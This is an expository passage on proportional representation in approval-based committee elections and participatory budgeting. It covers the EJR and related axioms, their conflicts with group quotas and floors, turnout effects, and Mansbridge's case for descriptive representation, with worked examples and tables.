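Such a committee always exists, but the lowest possible α depends on the ballots. Only values above k/(k+1), which corresponds to the Droop quota, are possible in every election. Finding the lowest value is NP-hard for both axioms, but checking a given committee against α-JR is easy. For each unelected candidate, one counts the supporters who approve no winner, then multiplies the largest count by k/n.

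The table applies this to the three classes. For the budget, a group counts as having a claim if its share covers at least α times the cost of the projects it agrees on.

| Class | Outcome | Lowest α for JR | Lowest α for EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | a1 to a10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Too small | a1 to a9, m1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Divided | a1 to a10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divided | a1 to a8, two from the minority | 0.10 | 0.89 |
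| Too costly | Ten projects | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Too costly | Eight projects, ramp | 0 | 0.94 |

Minimising α for JR selects m1 and the ramp but does not help the divided minority. Minimising α for EJR favours the majority in every class, because a lower threshold also strengthens the majority's claim to the last seats. In the first class, the majority has 92 percent of the voters it needs for a tenth seat, while the minority has 80 percent of what it needs for its first. Becker and Frank prove that the D'Hondt method achieves the lowest α for EJR whenever the blocks are separate.

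Even a committee that satisfies α-JR can neglect a large labelled group. Becker and Frank describe a company with four locations, each with a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two working students. All five employees at each location approve their own local candidate. The four managers also approve a candidate of their own, as do the four salespeople and the four engineers. The committee has three seats.

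Electing three local candidates leaves out the five people at one location, so α is 5·3/20 = 0.75. Electing the candidates of the three professions lowers α to 0.3, because the voters left out share a candidate only in pairs at the same location. Becker and Frank consider this second committee fairer, but it leaves out all eight students, who are 40 percent of the staff, whereas the local candidates leave out only five people. A floor for students as a labelled group would rule out the second committee.

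In 6,400 simulated elections for each of two models, with up to 60 voters and 15 candidates, the lowest possible α for EJR was often closer to 0 than to 1. Proportional Approval Voting, Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares usually came fairly close to this minimum, though in some elections their α was more than four times as high.

### Individual representation

The axioms can also leave out members of a group that does have a claim to representation, since they require only some of its members to approve winners. Suppose eight voters elect two people. Voters 1 to 4 approve Ana, voters 5 to 8 approve Ben, and voters 2 to 7 also approve Cem. Proportional Approval Voting elects Cem with either Ana or Ben. If it elects Cem and Ana, voter 8 approves neither winner, although voters 5 to 8 are numerous enough for a seat and all approve Ben. EJR allows this because voters 5, 6 and 7 approve Cem.

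Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, extend the guarantee to every voter. For a voter i, let f(i) be the largest ℓ for which i belongs to an ℓ-cohesive group. Individual representation requires that

voter i approves at least f(i) winners, for every i

Here f(i) is 1 for all eight voters, so Ana and Ben must win. A weaker condition, semi-strong JR, requires only that every voter with f(i) ≥ 1 approves at least one winner.

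Neither condition can always be satisfied. Both are impossible in the 12-voter election with four candidates and three seats, and Brill and colleagues show that even a much weaker form of individual representation can be impossible. In an election with 12 voters, three seats and eight candidates, suppose four voters each approve a separate pair of candidates and the other eight voters approve everyone. The threshold is four. Each of the four voters can join the other eight in a group of nine that agrees on a pair of candidates, which is enough for two seats. All four therefore have a claim to two winners, but because their pairs don't overlap, three seats cannot give each of them even one.

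It is NP-hard to decide whether a committee satisfying either condition exists. If the voters can be ordered, for example from left to right, so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive, a fast algorithm by Brill and colleagues gives each voter i at least f(i)/2 − 2 approved winners. This partial guarantee does little for small minorities, because the bound is zero or less for any voter with a claim to four seats or fewer.

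They also simulated elections with 100 voters and 50 candidates under six models. Individual representation was often possible, and in two of the models it almost always was. In another model, where each voter approved neighbouring candidates on a line, it was almost never possible with 35 seats or fewer. No rule they tested found a committee that provided individual representation every time one existed.

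Giving everyone a representative can also conflict with proportionality. In another of their examples, eight voters fill four seats. The first four approve Ada and Bo. The fifth approves Cleo, Dan and Eve, while the sixth approves only Cleo, the seventh only Dan and the eighth only Eve. The threshold is two voters, so semi-strong JR requires electing Cleo, Dan and Eve. That leaves one seat for the first four voters, who are half the electorate and have a claim to two under EJR.

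Neither condition changes anything for the minorities in the first two classes, because their members belong to no cohesive group and f(i) is therefore zero for every member i.

### Distinctive representation

*Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some committees should reflect as many groups as possible instead of giving large groups more seats. A summary of a public debate, for example, may need to include each major opinion once. The paper therefore studies ways to strengthen JR without moving towards proportionality. One is strong JR, which requires that whenever a group of at least n/k voters all approve some candidate, the committee includes a candidate they all approve.

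Like semi-strong JR, it cannot always be satisfied. One can instead maximise the share of sufficiently popular candidates whose supporters are represented in this way. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm always reaches at least 63 percent of it. But the committee that maximises this share may leave one group with no representation, violating even ordinary JR.

Strong JR also does little for a minority with distinctive views. If everyone approves one inoffensive candidate, electing that candidate satisfies the axiom for every group. Distinctive representation rules this out by requiring, in addition to JR, that every winner have exactly ⌈n/k⌉ supporters, just enough for a seat.

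In the earlier example with ten separate favourites and ten candidates whom all 100 voters approve, distinctive representation requires electing the ten favourites, which EJR rules out. A minority of ten voters would get its own candidate but would approve only one winner instead of ten.

Few elections have enough candidates with exactly the right number of supporters, and deciding whether a suitable committee exists is NP-complete. Chingoma and colleagues therefore propose a local version that can always be satisfied. A fast algorithm finds such a committee as follows:

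1. Start with any committee that satisfies JR.
2. Look for a swap that replaces a winner with someone whose number of supporters is closer to ⌈n/k⌉ and that preserves JR. Do not replace a candidate who has at least n/k supporters with one who has fewer.
3. Make the swap that brings the number closest, and repeat until no such swap remains.

They tested this algorithm on 152 elections derived from US Supreme Court opinions and 16 from voting experiments held alongside French presidential elections, for committees of two to seven members. Semi-strong JR was possible much more often than strong JR. The table gives the average share of candidates with at least n/k supporters for whom every supporter approved some winner:

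| Rule | French data | Supreme Court data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Shares, completed with Phragmén's rule | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Greedy semi-strong JR | 100% | 94.9% |
| Simplified Cohesive Nash | 100% | 98.6% |
| Local distinctive representation | 99.6% | 79.5% |

The Cohesive Nash rule maximises the product of the numbers of represented voters in all cohesive groups. The full version satisfies semi-strong JR whenever possible. The simplified version considers only each candidate's complete set of supporters.

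The local method did worst on this measure in the Supreme Court data, where almost every candidate had enough supporters for a claim once there were three seats. It did well on a different measure of diversity, the share of distinct ballots that remain distinct when one looks only at the winners. The experiments did not track any labelled group, so they do not show which minorities would benefit.

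The local version does not require electing m1 in the first class, because its last condition prevents a candidate with only eight supporters from replacing one of the majority's candidates. Without that condition, m1 would have to win, but in the divided class nine of the ten seats would go to candidates with one supporter each, leaving the 80 majority voters with only one seat.

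## Groups that quotas leave out

An outcome can meet every group quota and still neglect voters who are numerous and united enough to have a claim under JR or EJR. The three hypothetical votes below each isolate one cause. In the first, the candidates' labels do not match what voters want. In the second, the neglected group has no label. In the third, meeting the floor uses seats that a larger group has a claim to.

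### A label that does not match support

Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of ten, with a floor of three seats for minority candidates. Six minority candidates, m1 to m6, and ten others, a1 to a10, stand for election.

- 30 voters approve m1, m2 and m3
- 70 voters approve m4, m5, m6 and a1 to a10

The feasible committee with the most approvals consists of m4, m5, m6 and seven of the other candidates. Each member has 70 approvals, for a total of 700, and the committee meets the floor. But the 30 voters approve none of its members. These voters all approve the same three candidates, and ten such voters are enough to claim a seat, so the committee violates JR.

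Electing m1, m2 and m3 with seven candidates approved by the 70 voters would satisfy both the floor and EJR, but it would lower the total to 580 approvals. A rule that maximises total approvals therefore meets the floor by electing the minority candidates whom the larger group likes. Proportional Approval Voting would elect m1, m2 and m3 even without a floor, because a third seat for the 30 voters adds 30/3 = 10 points, whereas an eighth for the 70 would add 70/8 = 8.75.

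The floor fails these voters even if they are the minority. Celis and colleagues describe a proportional quota that gives each label its share of the seats, rounded up or down. They define that share as the fraction of voters who belong to the group or, more generally, prefer it. These definitions give different numbers here because, if the 30 voters are the minority, 30 percent of the electorate belongs to it but every voter approves three minority candidates. A quota of exactly three seats matches the minority's size, but m4, m5 and m6 fill it. A floor based on the minority's own ballots, as in Relia's model, would avoid this.

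The organisers could instead raise the floor. With a floor of four, at least one of m1, m2 and m3 must win, which satisfies JR. EJR requires all three, so the floor would have to be six. Raising the floor works only because the 70 voters approve just three minority candidates. If they approved ten, even a floor of ten would not guarantee the other 30 voters a seat.

### A group without a label

In the next example, a city has a budget of 100 and two districts. District A has 60 voters and a share of 60, and district B has 40 voters and a share of 40.

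| Group | Voters | Projects they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 20 in A, 10 in B | A cycle path that costs 30 |
| Other residents of A | 40 | Six local projects at 10 each |
| Other residents of B | 30 | Four local projects at 10 each |

We can measure a voter's satisfaction by the amount the city spends on projects the voter approves, then add up these amounts for the residents of each district.

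District A could buy all six local projects with its 60, for a satisfaction of 40 × 60 = 2,400. Buying the path and three local projects would give it only 1,800, so its floor under district fairness is 2,400. District B could buy its four local projects, for a satisfaction of 30 × 40 = 1,200. Buying the path and one local project would give it 600, so its floor is 1,200.

If the city funds the path, it has 70 left. The path gives district A a satisfaction of 600, and each local project adds 400, so A needs five of them to reach its floor. District B gets 300 from the path and 300 from each local project, so it needs three. Those eight projects cost 80, which is 10 more than the city has left. Without the path, each district needs all its local projects, and the ten together cost exactly 100. The only district-fair outcome therefore funds the ten local projects and leaves the cyclists with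 nothing. The result is the same if satisfaction is the number of approved projects.

This outcome violates EJR because the cyclists are 30 percent of the voters, they all approve the path, and their share of the budget would pay for it in full.

It also violates EJR up to one project, because adding the path would bring each cyclist only to 30, and the axiom requires the extra project to take at least one of them above 30. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, use the same strict condition and also require the extra project to come from the set the group proposes. Without this second requirement, an unrelated project of great value to one member could satisfy the group's claim.

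*Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) defines the relaxed axiom with "at least" instead of "more than". The ten local projects satisfy that version, but so would any outcome that leaves out the only project a group wants, because adding the project always brings the members up to the required total. The strict version does require that some member get something.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter 1 unit of money. The cyclists can pay for the path, the other residents of A can pay for four local projects, and the other residents of B for three. This division uses the whole budget and is the only one that satisfies EJR.

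| Funded projects | Each cyclist | Each other resident of A | Each other resident of B | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten local projects | 0 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Path, four in A, three in B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2,200 | 1,200 |

District B still reaches its floor exactly. District A falls short by 200, but one more local project would add 400, so the outcome is district-fair up to one project. Relaxing district fairness by one project resolves the conflict, but relaxing EJR by one project does not.

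The city could try to protect the cyclists by giving them their own floor. If it also kept both district floors, no outcome would be feasible, because the path and the eight local projects together cost 110. It could instead replace the districts with three groups (cyclists, other residents of A and other residents of B), but it would have to know before the vote that cycling was the interest that mattered.

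### A floor that is too high

Suppose 100 voters elect a ten-member committee with a floor of three minority seats. Ten of the voters approve only minority candidates, and the other 90 approve only majority candidates. Voters within each block approve the same people, and each block has enough candidates to fill all ten seats.

The ten minority voters have a claim to one seat but get three. That leaves seven for the other 90 voters, who have a claim to nine, so the committee violates both PJR and EJR.

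To find the largest floor compatible with EJR, let s be the number of minority voters and let q = k·s/n be their exact share of the k seats. The majority's exact share is k − q, and EJR guarantees it this number rounded down:

⌊k − q⌋ = k − ⌈q⌉

This leaves the minority at most ⌈q⌉ seats. If the minority gets ⌈q⌉ seats and the majority gets the rest, each block has at least its proportional share rounded down, which is enough for EJR when the blocks are separate. The largest floor compatible with EJR is therefore ⌈q⌉, the minority's proportional share rounded up.

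| Minority voters out of 100 | Exact share of ten seats | Seats guaranteed by EJR | Largest compatible floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.1 | 2 | 3 |

A floor of one seat is always compatible with EJR, even for a single voter. But no compatible floor can add more than one seat to what EJR guarantees. A floor of three seats is compatible only if the minority has at least 21 voters or, if it has only ten, the committee has at least 21 seats.

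The Droop versions of the axioms are more restrictive, and the largest floor compatible with them is (k + 1)·s/n, rounded down. With 100 voters and ten seats, this floor never exceeds the number of seats the minority already secures with its own ballots.

The limit under ordinary EJR also depends on there being only two blocks. Suppose the other 90 voters form six blocks of 15. Each block's exact share is 1.5 seats, but EJR guarantees it only one. The six blocks can therefore claim only six seats in total, and EJR does not directly cap the number of seats a block gets, so a floor of four for the ten minority voters would be compatible with EJR, although their exact share is one.

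### Justified upper quota

*Beyond Lower Quota* addresses over-representation with an axiom called justified upper quota. Like EJR, it uses only the ballots. The quota of a group of voters is k times its fraction of the electorate, rounded up. A committee violates the axiom if there are a winner c and a loser d such that:

- every supporter of c approves more winners than the quota of c's supporters
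- after replacing c with d, some non-empty group of d's supporters has no member who approves more winners than that group's quota

The second condition is needed because some over-representation is unavoidable. Suppose three voters fill six seats. Two of them approve three candidates each, the third approves only one, and their ballots don't overlap. Each voter's quota is two seats, but a full committee must give at least one voter three seats. The axiom allows a division of 3, 2 and 1, since no swap would help, but rules out 3, 3 and 0, because the third voter's candidate could replace one of the other voters' candidates.

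When voters form separate blocks, the axiom allows each block at most its share of seats, rounded up. In the example with six blocks of 15, the floor for the ten minority voters can therefore be at most one seat. With only two blocks, the axiom is equivalent to EJR, because any seat one block gets above its rounded-up share reduces the other block below its guaranteed share.

With more blocks, a committee can satisfy either axiom and violate the other. *Beyond Lower Quota* gives an example with 11 seats and blocks of 24, 36, 35 and 15 voters, whose exact shares are 2.4, 3.6, 3.5 and 1.5:

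| Seats for the four blocks | EJR | Justified upper quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 2 | violated | satisfied |
| 2, 5, 3, 1 | satisfied | violated |
| 2, 4, 4, 1 | satisfied | satisfied |

A floor equal to a block's rounded-up share is always compatible with both axioms, however many separate blocks there are. The remaining seats are enough to give every other block its rounded-down share, and no other block needs to exceed its rounded-up share.

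Justified upper quota also rules out the committee that met the minority floor with m4, m5 and m6. The 70 voters have a quota of seven but approve all ten members. The other 30 voters approve none of them, although their quota is three. The axiom requires electing m1, m2 and m3. A cap on minority candidates would not achieve this, because the over-represented voters share no label.

Proportional Approval Voting, Phragmén's rule and the Method of Equal Shares can all violate the axiom. *Beyond Lower Quota* illustrates this with simulated elections for ten seats, with two groups of 50 voters. Each voter approves the ten candidates closest to them on a map. One group has only ten candidates nearby, so its members all vote alike, while the other has 90, so its members' votes are spread across many candidates. Over 1,000 elections, Proportional Approval Voting gave the second group an average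 of 3.5 seats, although it was half the electorate.

Adams-AV, a rule that does satisfy the axiom, gave the scattered group 7.5 seats. It first maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner, then breaks ties with a score similar to that of Proportional Approval Voting. This can help very small groups at the expense of large ones. In the earlier election with ten seats and blocks of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 voters, Adams-AV would give the blocks 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 seats, which leaves the largest block one short of the six seats that EJR guarantees it.

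Finding the winners under Adams-AV is NP-hard, but the paper also gives a fast rule that satisfies the axiom. The rule starts with all the candidates. While more than k remain, it finds those whose supporters all approve more of the remaining candidates than their quota allows, and removes the one with the fewest supporters. If there are no such candidates, any k of the remaining candidates can form the committee. The paper proves that a committee satisfying both justified upper quota and EJR always exists if some seats may stay empty, but leaves the question open for full committees.

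### The case for descriptive presence

Some political theorists argue that a group's presence on a committee has value that approval counts don't measure. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) defends descriptive representation, in which representatives share the typical experiences or outward characteristics of the people they represent. Her argument depends on the representative body's function.

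Mansbridge holds that when members vote on conflicting interests, each interest should have power in proportion to the number of people who share it. A representative from outside a group can often serve its interests, since they may lose the next election if they don't vote as the group wants. Mansbridge's standard of proportional power is close to the proportionality axioms, and it supports neither the three seats for ten voters nor the committee without m1, m2 and m3.

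Deliberation is different because members have to contribute knowledge and perspectives, and shared experience is harder to replace. In theory, one person may be enough to bring a perspective into the discussion. In practice, Mansbridge argues, disadvantaged groups often need more:

- several members can develop ideas together that go against the prevailing view
- members may hesitate to state a minority position until there are enough of them, and others may doubt that a lone speaker's view is widely shared
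- much of the work takes place in subcommittees, and one person cannot sit on all of them
- no group is uniform, so it takes several people to express its internal disagreements

The argument for a single voice is compatible with EJR, which allows a floor of one seat even for a minority too small to be guaranteed one. Mansbridge uses the other reasons only to show why a group needs its full proportional share. They could also support three seats out of ten, because one member can't provide a critical mass or cover several subcommittees. But if the group is a tenth of both the voters and the population, three seats exceed the share that Mansbridge's argument supports.

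Mansbridge considers internal diversity the most important of these reasons, and it counts against filling the whole floor with m4, m5 and m6. A committee with all three has minority members, but none that the 30 voters chose. Mansbridge compares two Black members of the US Congress, William Gray, who did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. Having both in Congress represents African Americans better in deliberation than having only one.

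Mansbridge also discusses the drawbacks of descriptive representation. The greatest is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature and therefore want the same things. Another is weaker accountability, because voters may trust a representative who resembles them even when that person neglects their interests. Both problems could arise with the committee that includes m4, m5 and m6 if officials treat its three minority seats as proof that the minority is represented.

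None of this helps to justify leaving out the cycle path. The argument for descriptive presence is about deliberation, so it applies to the people who draw up and discuss proposals, not to the projects that are funded. The final division of the money is a decision between competing interests, for which Mansbridge's standard is proportionality.

A more radical position is that small groups should get more than their proportional share even when members only vote. Celis and colleagues attribute this view to Koriyama and colleagues and mention that floors can express it, for example by following Penrose's square-root law. If seats are proportional to the square root of a group's size, blocks of 90 and 10 voters divide ten seats 3 to 1, so the ten voters get 2.5 seats. Someone who accepts this principle has a reason to reject EJR for such elections.

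### Remedies for past exclusion

A floor may also compensate for barriers that have kept a group out. Mansbridge suggests asking why a group has fewer representatives than expected by chance, and whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves. If they do, the next question is whether dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so. A group that the law once barred from voting clearly meets this test. Cyclists and most groups that are merely small probably would not.

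This test answers the objection that if women can have a quota, left-handed people could demand one too. It also limits how long a floor should last, since Mansbridge expects the need for one to disappear once the barriers do. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo question how soon that will happen. In *Exclusion by Design*, they argue that some party elites intentionally exclude women and people of colour because they do not want those groups' interests represented. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge says the effort devoted to descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

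The purpose of participatory budgeting may be to remedy past neglect. TASC's *Participatory Budgeting in Europe* (2026) describes the original Brazilian version as a radical programme meant partly to address historic inequalities, whereas European cities mostly use theirs to select discretionary projects. Under the Method of Equal Shares, a neglected neighbourhood gets no more per voter than a well-equipped one, so a city that wants to make up for past neglect has to depart from equal shares.

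The reply is that floors take seats or funding from other groups. In the election with a floor of three, the 90 voters lose two seats, and some of them may belong to other disadvantaged groups that have no floor. The cyclists' loss is harder to defend, because district floors can take away their share of the budget even if neither district has ever been neglected. Anyone who defends a floor as a remedy has to show why the group it protects has a stronger claim than the group that loses out, which can't be determined from the ballots.

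### Low turnout

Under proportionality axioms, a group's guaranteed representation depends on its share of the ballots, so members who don't vote don't increase it. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 300 of them in a minority. If 10 minority residents and 90 others vote, turnout is 3.3 percent in the minority and 12.9 percent among everyone else. EJR then guarantees the minority one seat out of ten, whereas a floor matching its share of the population would be three seats.

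Turnout in participatory budgeting differs between groups. Pape and Lim, in *Beyond the "Usual Suspects"?*, studied votes in Chicago whose organisers wanted to involve people who seldom take part in politics. Voters were more likely than the local population as a whole to be white, college-educated and from higher-income households.

However, the pattern varies from place to place. Public Agenda found that Hispanic residents were under-represented among voters in most of the communities it studied, as were people aged 18 to 44 and those with less formal education (Route Fifty, 2016). Black and low-income residents voted at least in proportion to their numbers, and women were over-represented almost everywhere. These turnout figures could justify a floor for Hispanic residents in many places, but not for women.

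*Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (2023) finds more interest among people of higher socioeconomic status, but also among younger, Latine and Black respondents. Its evidence suggests that this unequal interest may not change policy outcomes radically, so lower turnout doesn't necessarily mean that the results would be very different if everyone voted.

Cities can try to raise turnout instead of correcting for low turnout. According to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*, a text and email campaign in Brazil raised turnout in a budget vote by 4.7 percentage points. In Canada and the United States, turnout among under-represented groups was higher where civil society organisations helped to design and run the process, though these organisations may be more active in places where people already participate. Voting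 on a budget may also encourage people to vote in other elections. *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023) compares participants with similar people who had no exposure to participatory budgeting, and estimates that taking part raised their probability of voting by 8.4 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for groups that often vote less, including young, Black and lower-income people.

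These gains would not close a gap as large as the one in the example, so a floor may still be useful. But the floor lets the ten minority voters fill three seats on behalf of 300 residents, and the 290 who did not vote may want something else. If the floor applies to candidates rather than voters, even those ten may have no say in who fills the seats.

District budgets are typically based on population, according to Hershkowitz and colleagues. This corrects for differences in turnout between districts, because a district keeps its share however few of its residents vote. It does not help groups whose members are spread across several districts.

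The town could also give ballots different weights. If each minority ballot counted as about 3.9 ballots, the minority would have 30 percent of the total weight, and EJR applied to the weighted ballots would guarantee a united minority three seats. The ten minority voters could use this weight to support candidates with any label. But the town would have to record which group each voter belonged to and persuade the other 90 voters that their ballots should count for less.

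## Proportionality axioms for elections that have quotas

A quota can make justified representation (JR) impossible to satisfy. Suppose a club must elect one man and one woman to its board. Half the voters approve only Adam, and the other half approve only Boris. With two seats, half the electorate is enough to entitle a group to representation, so JR requires both Adam and Boris to win, but the quota allows only one of them.

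Most quotas still allow a large degree of proportionality, so the club doesn't have to give it up whenever it has a quota. Researchers have changed the definition of a claim so that a group of voters can claim seats only if this leaves the other voters what they are due.

### Base EJR

Masařík and colleagues count a set of candidates as feasible if it is a permitted committee or part of one. Adam alone is therefore feasible, even though the board still needs a woman. A group S of the n voters deserves ℓ candidates if it has an answer to every feasible set T that the other voters might want. One possible answer is that S can add ℓ candidates approved by all its members to T without breaking a quota. The other is that S is large enough to override T:

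|S|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ)

The right-hand side is the fraction of the |T| + ℓ disputed seats that S would get. Base EJR requires every group that deserves ℓ candidates to have at least one member who approves ℓ or more winners.

In the club, Adam's supporters cannot add him to the set T = {Boris}. Two seats are in dispute and Adam would take one, so his supporters need more than half the electorate. They have exactly half, so they deserve nothing, and the same is true of Boris's supporters. If the split is 51 to 49 in Adam's favour, his supporters pass the test, so Adam must win and the other 49 percent have no claim.

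A short list makes a stronger objection than a long one. Boris and a woman together also leave no room for Adam, but Adam would then take only a third of the disputed seats, which his half of the voters could override. In general, S must be able to fit its ℓ candidates alongside any feasible T with

|T| ≤ ℓ·(n − |S|)/|S|

This is the number of seats the other voters would get at the same rate of seats per voter. Masařík and colleagues also state the condition with "<" instead of "≤", but with that version, both halves of the club would have a claim, and no committee could satisfy both claims.

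Without quotas, the only limit is the number of seats k, and the test becomes the Droop threshold, |S| > ℓ·n/(k+1).

With quotas, a group's claim depends on which category its candidates are in. In another of the paper's examples, a committee has 10 seats for one category of candidates and 20 for another, which we can call islands and mainland. Suppose 41 percent of the voters approve the same 11 mainland candidates and nobody else. They deserve eight seats, because blocking eight of their candidates takes at least 13 other mainland candidates, and 8/(8 + 13) is about 0.38, less than 0.41. They don't deserve nine, because 12 others are enough to block nine, and 9/(9 + 12) is about 0.43, more than 0.41.

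If these voters also agree on four island candidates, they deserve ten seats. They would do better if EJR applied to each category separately, since 41 percent of the voters can claim four of the ten island seats and eight of the 20 mainland seats. But when each category has only one seat, separate treatment gives a group of 30 percent no claim to any seat, even if its members agree on all of them. Under Base EJR, a group of 30 percent that agrees on ten such seats deserves three.

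### Why Base EJR is always possible

Masařík and colleagues prove that every election has an outcome satisfying Base EJR, whatever the constraints. They first divide the voters into groups by picking the group that deserves the most candidates, setting its members aside, and repeating this with the remaining voters. Let S₁, S₂, … be the groups and ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … the numbers of candidates they deserve.

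All these claims can be met together. Suppose the claims of every group except Sᵣ can be met together, but Sᵣ cannot add its ℓᵣ candidates. Since Sᵣ deserves them, it must be large enough to override the others, so its share of the voters exceeds ℓᵣ divided by the sum of all the claims. If this happened whichever group we left until last, adding the inequalities would give 1 > 1, because the groups' shares of the voters add up to 1, and so do their shares of the claims. This is impossible, so at least one group can add its candidates to those of the others.

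The resulting outcome satisfies Base EJR. In any group that deserves ℓ candidates, the first member whom the procedure set aside belonged to a group that deserved at least ℓ, so that voter approves at least ℓ winners.

### Restrained EJR

Mavrov, Munagala and Shen (2023), in *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints*, started from the core, which lets a group object to a committee if its share of the seats could make all its members better off. With even a single cap, every possible committee can face an objection from some group. Suppose ten equal groups of voters are electing 100 members, and each group approves its own ten candidates. A cap allows at most ten of these 100 candidates to win, and candidates nobody approves fill the other seats. At least one group then has at most one approved winner. That group can always object, because its share is ten seats and electing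 its own ten candidates would respect the cap.

Such an objection ignores everyone else. Mavrov and colleagues therefore let the other voters keep some of the current winners first. For a group S and a committee of k members, the test works like this:

1. S has a share of k′ = ⌊k·|S|/n⌋ seats.
2. The other voters keep up to k − k′ of the current winners.
3. S adds up to k′ candidates, and the result must respect the quotas.

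Restrained EJR applies this test to groups that agree. S can block the committee if, whichever winners the other voters keep, the new committee would contain more candidates approved by all of S than the number of current committee members that any voter in S approves. A committee satisfies the axiom if no group can block it. In the example with ten groups, the other voters can keep all the popular winners, which uses up the cap, so S can't block.

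In the club with a 51–49 split, this protection is too strong. If Boris wins, Adam's supporters still have a claim to one seat, but Boris's supporters can keep him, and there is no place for a second man. Restrained EJR therefore allows Boris, the smaller group's candidate, to win, whereas Base EJR requires Adam.

Masařík and colleagues combine the strengths of both axioms in a third, which they call EJR. It uses the same test as Base EJR, but T can contain only winning candidates. A group therefore has to pass the test for fewer sets T, so it deserves at least as much as under Base EJR. The paper proves that EJR implies both Base EJR and Restrained EJR.

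### Two elections that separate the axioms

In the first election, voters choose 50 men and 50 women. Half of the voters approve 50 of the men, and the other half approve 50 different men. Nobody approves any women, so they disagree only about the men's seats.

Restrained EJR allows the first half of the voters to win all 50 men's seats. The second half has a share of 50 seats, but the first half can keep its 50 men, which leaves only women's seats. Masařík and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of Restrained EJR because gender quotas are among the most natural constraints. Base EJR requires 25 men from each side, because blocking 25 of one side's candidates takes at least 26 other men, and 25/51 is slightly less than that side's one-half share of the voters.

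The second election has 20 seats and two regions, North and South, with at most 14 winners allowed from each. Half the voters approve ten northern candidates. The other half approve three other northerners and ten southerners. The North also has several candidates whom nobody approves.

A committee with seven of the first half's candidates and all 13 of the second half's satisfies Base EJR, which guarantees the first half only seven seats. The guarantee stops at seven because seven other northerners would leave no room for eight of the first half's candidates under the cap of 14, and eight is more than half of the 15 seats in dispute. But this objection to an eighth seat is rather artificial, because at least four of those seven northerners have no supporters.

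Restrained EJR rules this committee out. The first half's share is ten seats, and the second half can keep at most ten winners. If the second half keeps its three northerners and seven southerners, for example, the first half can add all ten of its own candidates, for a total of 13 northerners. A committee of the first half's ten candidates and the ten southerners would satisfy all three axioms, and every voter would approve ten winners.

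| Election | Base EJR | Restrained EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man and one woman, voters split 51–49 | The larger group's man wins | Any man can win | The larger group's man wins |
| 50 men and 50 women | 25 approved winners for each half | One half may get none | 25 approved winners for each half |
| 20 seats, at most 14 per region | At least 7 for the first half | All 10 for the first half | All 10 for the first half |

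### Existence and Pareto optimality

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome gives some voter more approved winners and nobody fewer. Proportionality axioms don't always ensure Pareto optimality. When the club's voters split evenly, all three axioms allow the seat reserved for a man to go to one whom nobody approves, although electing Adam or Boris instead would give half the voters one more approved winner and nobody fewer.

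Base EJR is always compatible with Pareto optimality. It defines what a group deserves independently of who wins, so an improvement that leaves nobody worse off can't break the guarantee. The other two axioms lack this property because they test a group's claim against the actual winners. A different committee might satisfy everyone at least as much but contain winners that make it easier for some group to object.

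| Axiom | Can it always be satisfied? | Always compatible with Pareto optimality? |
|---|---|---|
| Base EJR | Yes | Yes |
| Restrained EJR | Yes | No |
| EJR | Yes under matroid constraints, unknown in general | No |

Masařík and colleagues prove the conflict using an artificial election with 5,250 voters and 5,250 seats. They choose the feasible outcomes so that for each one, either a group of voters can object to it or another feasible outcome is better for some voters and worse for none. The proof does not show that ordinary quotas cause such conflicts.

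They left open whether an outcome satisfying the strongest of the three axioms exists under all constraints, and the question appears to be still open as of December 2026. Papers published in 2026 that build on their work give exact guarantees for matroid constraints and approximate ones for other constraints, but don't resolve the question.

The restrained core, which doesn't require groups to agree, can be empty. Without quotas, some committee is always in the core, but one cap is enough to change this. Mavrov and colleagues use four voters and six parties, one for each pair of voters, and only that pair approves the party's candidates. With 640 seats, at most 600 of which can go to party candidates, the argument works as follows:

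- Each party candidate has two supporters, so the four voters have at most 1,200 approved winners between them, counting a winner once for each supporter.
- A single voter has a share of 160 seats. The other three can keep 480 winners, which still leaves the voter 120 seats under the cap. Every voter must therefore have at least 120 approved winners, or that voter would object.
- Two voters can similarly secure 280 seats for their joint party, so only one voter can have fewer than 280.
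- The third-lowest total is then at most (1,200 − 120 − 280)/2 = 400. The three voters with the lowest totals can together choose at least 440 party candidates, each approved by two of them, and this is enough to make all three better off.

A weaker guarantee holds for every kind of constraint. Mavrov and colleagues choose the feasible committee with the highest sum of ln(1 + uᵢ), where uᵢ is the number of winners voter i approves. With this committee, no group can use its restrained share to give every member at least e·(uᵢ + 1) approved winners (e ≈ 2.72). The committee can be very hard to find, so the result mainly shows that a reasonably stable committee exists.

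### Which quotas form a matroid

Matroid constraints, under which some member of a larger feasible set can always join a smaller one, allow much stronger results.

Caps on groups that don't overlap have this property. A larger set must have more members than a smaller one in at least one group, so the smaller set is below that group's cap and can take another member from it. Floors work the same way, because a floor for one group limits the seats available to everyone else. For example, on a committee of four with a floor of two women, a set is feasible if it has at most four members and at most two men, assuming enough women stand.

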